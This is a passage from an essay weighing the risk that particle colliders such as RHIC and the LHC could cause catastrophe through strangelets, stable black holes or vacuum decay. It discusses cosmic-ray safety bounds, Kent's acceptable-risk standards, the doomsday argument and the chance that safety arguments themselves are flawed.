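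In five billion years, the Moon has had about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei at AGS energies or above. Dividing by a million leaves 10^22 useful trials. None of them destroyed the Moon, so the chance of disaster per collision should be below about one in 10^22. For RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions, the limit is then 2 × 10^−11. Stricter assumptions about which collisions count give weaker limits:

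| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon | Limit for ten years of RHIC | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10^28 | 2 × 10^−11 | Iron is as good as gold, and the lower energy is no worse for making strangelets |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^22 | 10^−5 | Iron is as good as gold |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 10^23 | 2 × 10^−6 | One heavy nucleus is enough, and the lower energy is no worse |
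| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^17 | None | One heavy nucleus is enough |

"Gold" here includes every element with more than 70 protons. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on the limit in the top row, because both theory and earlier experiments suggested that strangelets form more readily at lower energies.

The Moon gives no useful limit for collisions between gold nuclei, such as those in RHIC. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, pointed out that strangelets might be stable only above about 300 protons and neutrons in size. Two gold nuclei contain 394 in total, but two iron nuclei contain only 112. Leslie's remark that cosmic rays would make only tiny lumps therefore still has some force, even on the Moon.

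### Exploding stars, and how strangelets might escape notice

Dar and colleagues worried more about speed. If strangelets always emerged from the middle of a collision, every one made on the Moon would be moving too fast to survive. So they considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space. A few pairs meet head-on with nearly equal energy, as in a collider, so any strangelet they made would move slowly. It would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars and be swept with the gas into a new star. There it would grow, and the star would probably explode like a supernova.

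Let p be the chance that one collision in RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10^16·p of them. Over ten billion years, a galaxy of 25 billion such stars would lose an average of 2.5 × 10^16·p stars a year. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and could hardly have missed a new kind that increased the total by half. So p must be below 10^−19. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, RHIC would cause a disaster less than once in 500 million years.

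This evidence also avoids Leslie's selection effect. If the Moon had exploded, there might be nobody on Earth to know about it, but astronomers can safely observe stars exploding in other galaxies.

The margin was much smaller for the LHC, whose lead nuclei would have about thirty times as much energy. Cosmic rays that energetic are rarer, and counting only these weakens the limit by a factor of 53,000. By the same arithmetic, the weaker limit allows up to one disaster in about 9,000 years of running, or a chance of one in a thousand over ten years. This is an upper bound under the worst assumptions, not an estimate of the risk. Dar and colleagues still thought it advisable to improve the limit, and noted that counting iron as well would strengthen it by a factor of 100 billion.

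Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways all these limits could fail. Iron might be a poor substitute for gold, in which case the Moon's survival would be weak evidence of safety. Strangelets might break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues assumed. If the safe speed were a tenth of their figure, the limit from supernovae would be a thousand times weaker. Strangelets might also become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main ingredient of the gas in space, but grow when they met heavier nuclei on Earth.

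Kent also considered strangelets that decay. One that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could come to rest at Brookhaven and start growing, but in space it would decay before any star formed around it. Leslie had raised a very similar objection in 1996, but about the upper atmosphere rather than interstellar space. Jaffe and colleagues, who thank Kent and Wagner for letters on the subject, replied that strangelets that evaporate should do so within about a ten-millionth of a second, barely long enough to come to rest in a laboratory.

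Neither they nor Kent cite Leslie, nor do Dar and colleagues or the scientists who reviewed the LHC for CERN in 2008. But they used some of the same sources as Leslie and reasoned similarly. The reviewers built on Hut and Rees, whose argument Leslie had criticised, and Dar and colleagues thank an M. Sher, presumably the Marc Sher whose review Leslie had used in 1994.

Kent noticed that the Brookhaven reviewers had changed their argument between versions. In October 1999 they claimed very large safety factors based on the Moon and other astronomical evidence. By May 2000 they conceded that, on the worst assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" for strangelets. They relied chiefly on theory instead, and pointed out that finding a gap in the evidence does not make a strangelet any more likely. Kent accepted that his objections did not affect the theoretical arguments.

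Calogero was more critical of how the laboratories had handled the reviews. He thought Brookhaven had asked for its review rather late, and that the reviewers, though competent and honest, were too concerned with public relations. He wanted a "red team" of experts assigned to argue that the experiment was dangerous, and a "blue team" to answer them.

### The LHC and stable black holes

By then CERN had appointed its own committee, and it published the committee's conclusions two years later. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found no basis for any conceivable threat. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated the work and agreed. Four of its five authors worked at CERN. CERN (2008) stated that its Scientific Policy Committee, a body of 20 outside scientists,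 had reviewed the report carefully.

By 2008 RHIC had been running for several years, and its results addressed some of Kent's doubts. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, produced particles in the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei. The particles' speeds were also spread at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. These results make iron a more credible substitute for gold, though they don't rule out a strangelet that is stable only above 300 protons and neutrons.

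The pattern was that of a very hot furnace, in which each added proton or neutron makes a nucleus nearly 300 times rarer. Ellis and colleagues calculated a chance of about 10^−13 of this process making even one ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons during the LHC's whole programme with lead. A strangelet of that size should be rarer still. *Safety of the LHC*, a public CERN statement still online in May 2026, adds that the LHC's first heavy-ion data confirmed the key ingredients of this calculation.

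Black holes had meanwhile become the main worry. The Brookhaven reviewers had dismissed them because gravity between particles is too weak, but extra dimensions might strengthen it enough at short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed that radiation, and a few theorists had suggested that some black holes might not evaporate. Wagner and Luis Sancho filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to prevent the LHC from starting, as Physics World reported, but the collider started up in 2008.

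Cosmic rays provide only limited reassurance about black holes, for the same reason as with strangelets. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, explain that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, the Earth or the Sun would stop it, so their survival is evidence that charged black holes are safe. A neutral one would hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth and carry on into space. One made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay, although most would escape.

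Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a volume like the Earth's. These are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. Its growth rate would then depend on the distance beyond which the extra dimensions no longer affect gravity. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do noticeable harm before the Sun dies, even under the assumptions that give the fastest growth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would destroy white dwarfs well within their known ages, even under the assumptions that give the slowest growth. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left.

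The argument applies only to white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field keeps cosmic rays away. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable stars, one of them about 2.5 billion years old. For a theory with seven dimensions in total, they find that no stage of a black hole's growth in such a star would take more than 80 million years.

Neutron stars are even denser, and a black hole would destroy them faster, but their magnetic fields shield them from most cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore consider neutron stars with companion stars. A cosmic ray that hits the companion could make a neutral black hole, which the neutron star's magnetic field would not deflect. The number of such events depends on how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons. This was uncertain, so white dwarfs provide firmer evidence.

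The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed this reasoning for the LHC, but noted that the white-dwarf argument would need further work for colliders of much higher energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, examined the question for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They excluded the production of stable charged black holes, though neutral ones had been the harder case for the LHC.

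The CERN Scientific Policy Committee saw no need for further work on the vacuum, declaring that catastrophic disruption would "never be a possibility at the LHC or any future accelerator". One of its reasons was that a bubble in a distant galaxy would have had visible effects. This is close to the oversight that Leslie had complained of in 1994, since nobody could see those effects and survive. The committee's other reason was that cosmic rays collide head-on at energies far above any that experiments on Earth will ever reach, though Leslie thought that experimenters might one day reach such energies.

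## How much caution a tiny chance of losing everything calls for

The chance that any planned collider will destroy the vacuum is extremely small. Whether it is small enough to accept depends on how great the loss would be (Leslie's sixth premise) and how reliable the calculation is (his fifth).

### Why extinction would be worse than billions of deaths

Leslie counted the people who would otherwise have lived as part of the loss. In his February 1996 article, he blamed "bad philosophy" for the view that the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. Many philosophers, he wrote, see ethics as just a way of reducing conflict among whatever people exist, and argue that people who never come to exist cannot have had a right to be born. He called such doctrines, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers", a further threat to our survival.

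Leslie was at least half serious. Times Higher Education printed a list of dangers from his book, with a heading for risks from philosophy. One of these is negative utilitarianism, the theory that what matters is reducing suffering. On a strict version of that theory, a vacuum bubble would be close to ideal if it killed everyone before a neuron could fire. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) still urged readers to resist philosophers who see no tragedy in extinction.

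Leslie's earlier reason for fearing vacuum decay more than nuclear war was that war would leave survivors. That reason carries much less weight if future people don't count. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asks whether killing all of us would be far worse than killing almost all of us, if the planet stayed fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on later generations. Kent answers yes, but he admits that nobody knows what most people think.

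Tännsjö (*Doom soon?*, 1997) sympathised with the main thrust of Leslie's book but complained that it neglected the repugnant conclusion. If we add up the value of lives, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could count as better than a smaller, flourishing one. This problem does not undermine Leslie's basic claim, which requires only that good future lives count for something. It matters more when someone multiplies by the number of future people, as Kent goes on to do.

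### The doomsday argument

Leslie also believed that extinction was more likely than it looked. Before considering the doomsday argument, he put the risk over the next five centuries at about 5 per cent. The argument concerns the share of all humans who ever live that are alive now. Because the population has grown so fast, that share would be about one in ten if humanity died out soon, but might be one in 10,000 if it lasted much longer. Leslie argued that we should be reluctant to think our place in history so exceptional.

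Leslie did not do the sum in the article, but his figures are enough for it. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how probable it makes the observation:

P(doom soon, given our place in history) = (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98

Leslie's figures make our place in history 1,000 times more likely if humanity goes extinct early, which would raise a 5 per cent risk of early extinction to 98 per cent. Yet he settled on 40 per cent, which requires a factor of only about 13. Bracewell complained in his review that Leslie had avoided standard actuarial methods and reported what he felt inclined to say.

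The most likely reason for the gap is that Leslie thought the future was probably not yet fixed. The doomsday argument treats us like a numbered ball drawn from an urn. A low number is evidence that the urn holds few balls, but the number of balls was fixed before the draw. If the length of human history still depends on chance events to come, there may be no fixed total that our position could give evidence about. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie described a "weakened form" of the argument that allows for this. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) conceded that the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world.

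The shooting room thought experiment illustrates the difficulty. People enter a room in groups, each ten times as large as the last, and someone rolls two dice for each group. If the roll is a double six, everyone in the room dies and the game ends; otherwise the group leaves unharmed and the next comes in. About nine-tenths of all who ever enter will die, but a person waiting for the roll has only a 1 in 36 chance of dying. The economist Robin Hanson discussed the case in a mailing-list post, *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996). He reported that Leslie accepted it as a counterexample, attributed this to the dice being undetermined, and replied that our own situation is different. Hanson thought Leslie's explanation was wrong.

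Others reject the argument altogether. Mark Greenberg, who reviewed *The End of the World* for the London Review of Books, objected that we are not a random sample of all humans. If you could have had any place in human history, you might well never have existed in a short history, because it would have fewer places. A future with 1,000 times as many people would make your existence 1,000 times more likely, which exactly cancels the shift towards doom. If you could only have lived when you do, your living now is equally likely whether or not humanity dies out soon, so there is again no shift towards doom.

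Leslie replied that the relevant chance is that of finding oneself in the twentieth century, given that one is human, not that of being born. When Greenberg pressed him, he added that a vast future population would make us exceptionally early even if we could not have lived later. Greenberg answered that this begs the question by assuming that a vast future is unlikely. Greenberg's position seems stronger, though whether to take one's own existence as given remains an open question. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of a book on selection effects, Bostrom (2002) held that nobody had yet refuted the argument, but that it fails in the end. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a universe with many civilisations and finds that, on many reasonable starting assumptions, the conclusion is only mildly pessimistic.

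Even if the argument is sound, it adds little to the case against accelerators. It raises the probability of every cause of early extinction by the same factor, about 20 if the total probability rises from 5 to 98 per cent and 8 if it rises to 40. The relative ranking of germ warfare and vacuum decay therefore doesn't change, and a risk of one in 10^20 remains negligible. Leslie nevertheless hoped, as *The Doomsday Argument* reports, that people who accepted the reasoning would work harder to reduce the dangers, for instance by taking care with very-high-energy experiments.

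### Why a low limit may not be low enough

Kent had already found gaps in the evidence that RHIC could not make dangerous strangelets. In the 2003 paper, he set those gaps aside and asked whether the limits would be reassuring if they were correct. He multiplied them by the six billion people then alive:

| Evidence | Limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Ceiling on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
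| Moon, iron nuclei at the lower AGS energy | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |
| Moon, "gold" on iron at the lower AGS energy | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 10^−5 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. A traveller who has taken ten flights without a crash can infer that fewer than about one flight in ten crashes, but that doesn't make one in ten the actual risk. Similarly, the limits for RHIC depend on how many natural collisions physicists can count, and all of them are compatible with a risk of zero. Kent says that the risk is zero if current theory is correct.

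Kent argued that an upper limit on the risk cannot by itself justify an experiment unless we would go ahead even if the risk were that high. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A 2 × 10^−8 chance of killing six billion, which amounts to an expected 120 deaths, is at least as bad, Kent argued, if one is averse to risk and counts each death in a catastrophe as no less serious than a single death. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel and had helped derive the limit from supernovae, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The result would be absurd as a forecast of deaths, but Kent used it only to test the claim that the limit was enough to justify the experiment.

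In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues had made that claim strongly, describing limits as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed that they had been misled by how unlikely the Moon's survival would be if RHIC were certain to cause a disaster. In that case, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be at most e^(−10,000). But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon could be just one, and the Moon would survive with a probability of e^(−1), or 37 per cent. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance.

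Marburger, Brookhaven's director, published a reassuring statement alongside the original review. Kent complained that neither Marburger nor the reviewers had compared the limits with the standards for other hazards. He compared them with British policy on nuclear waste, which called for efforts to reduce the risk to below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. A nuclear waste accident might kill about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger, so a consistent policy would require the risk of killing everyone to be well below 10^−15 a year.

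Kent's limit falls further if future people count. If ten billion people are alive at any time, and each lives for a century, then 10^17 people will live over the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. That is ten million times the present population, which lowers the limit to 10^−22 a year. Kent offers the calculation as a crude starting point. It assumes that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting that long, which Leslie doubted.

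None of the strangelet limits in the table meets even the weaker standard. The RHIC review's figures for vacuum decay, 2 × 10^−36 and 2 × 10^−26 over ten years, easily meet both standards. So by Kent's standard, the evidence on vacuum decay at RHIC was good enough, provided the cosmic-ray record it rests on is reliable.

### What our survival can prove

Leslie objected in 1994 that our record of survival might be untrustworthy, because only survivors can look at it. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a way to avoid this problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), and thanked both Leslie and Kent for comments. They accept that a record like ours would be compatible with vacuum decay sterilising a typical region of space every 10,000 years.

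Other planets provide evidence about the risk of some disasters. None from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and people on Earth could have lived to notice if one had. The same reasoning does not work for vacuum decay, because nobody could see it coming.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit how frequent such disasters could be. If disasters strike at random, once in τ years on average, a region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late for a habitable planet, which would be unlikely if disasters were frequent. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that τ is more than 2.5 billion years with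 95 per cent confidence, and more than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence.

So natural disasters of this kind happen less often than about once in a billion years. The RHIC review implied that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which puts the annual risk from accelerators below 10^−12. Tegmark and Bostrom call this "reassuringly small", though this bound is 1,000 times higher than Kent's weaker limit.

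For the vacuum, a factor of 1,000 is far too cautious. The RHIC review's 10^47 natural collisions between iron nuclei amount to about 10^37 a year. If these cause a disaster less than once in a billion years, the chance per collision is below 10^−46, and the risk from ten years of RHIC is below about 2 × 10^−35, only ten times the review's own figure. Leslie was right that the reviewers had overlooked a selection effect, but correcting for it makes little difference for collisions that have already occurred naturally in large numbers.

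The correction does nothing for collisions that nature has not performed, which were the ones Leslie warned about.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

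P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the reported figure. Lowering the reported figure further would hardly change the total.

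One in 1,000 is a plausible guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument from supernovae has about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance that something is wrong. People also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. Kent's own paper misstated one of the RHIC limits by a factor of two, an error he corrected twelve years later.

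Ord and colleagues also cite the selection effect as a flaw that experts missed, and credit Tegmark and Bostrom with noticing it after RHIC had run for five years. Leslie had pointed it out in print six years before RHIC started.

When they apply the formula to the LHC, the result depends almost entirely on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. For illustration, they allow 1,000 expected deaths and assume a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they think it "overly bold" to assume this without further argument. This seems too pessimistic. Even if the safety argument were flawed, the vacuum would still have to be metastable and a collision of two particles would still have to make a critical bubble, which is improbable for reasons that don't all depend on one calculation.

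Having several independent arguments for safety also makes a mistaken conclusion much less likely, as Ord and colleagues agree. For the LHC, both the record of cosmic-ray collisions and the theory of critical bubbles imply that the vacuum is safe. If each argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

For collisions at energies beyond those of cosmic rays, we have only theory to rely on. Strumia's estimate of about 10^−434 for the chance of a collision starting a Higgs bubble is then much less reassuring, because the chance that the theory is wrong is vastly greater. However improbable a theory makes a disaster, we can't be equally confident that the theory is right, which is a more defensible version of Leslie's fifth premise.

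Bostrom (2002) made a similar point in *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to humanity's future. He placed physics disasters eighth among the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, just below "something unforeseen" and above natural disease. He wrote that vacuum decay and strangelets seemed impossible on the best current theories, but that physicists do experiments because they don't know what will happen. He worried less about these two dangers than about others that nobody had thought of. He also suspected that something other than energy density might matter, and that future experiments might combine the relevant factors in new ways, for example by deliberately making very many particles collide.

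### The price of caution

If a small chance of unknown error is enough to rule out an experiment, it is hard to see which new experiments would be allowed. Laboratories routinely cool atoms far below any temperature known in nature, so natural events provide no evidence that this is safe. Ord and colleagues answer a simpler version of this objection, using the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel. The same reasoning probably applies to cold atoms, but it fails for very energetic collisions, because physicists have described how those could cause a disaster and there is no matching reason to fear leaving the machine switched off.

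Kent concedes that an experiment might also lead to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^−15. If we count 10^17 future lives when weighing an experiment's risks, we must also count them when weighing its benefits. A 10^−14 chance of a discovery that prevented extinction would outweigh a 10^−15 chance of causing extinction. Nobody can estimate either probability, so Kent's strictest limits cannot by themselves settle whether to run the experiment. He insists only that a laboratory relying on the benefits should say that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

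Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed another standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. An asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so perhaps an artificial risk below 10^−9 a year is acceptable. Kent was unpersuaded. He pointed out that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. Besides, people may be able to deflect an asteroid.

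Leslie's proposal avoids much of the loss to research, because no existing or planned accelerator comes near the energies he wanted to restrict. Delaying an experiment would also sacrifice less than banning it permanently, since a fifty-year delay loses only fifty years of benefits and physicists could use the time to look for errors in the theory. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have greatly strengthened the limits for RHIC before it ran at full power.

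Kent also had a better idea than Leslie of how to set the rules. He wanted society to agree on limits to risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the outcome to take part in the debate. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, would have cancelled the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up. Kent saw the same weakness at RHIC, where the physicists whom the laboratory consulted had applied their own ideas of acceptable risk.

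That would give Leslie's authorities definite limits to enforce, but no guidance on laboratories in countries that had not agreed to them. This is a serious gap, because a single experiment anywhere could cause human extinction.
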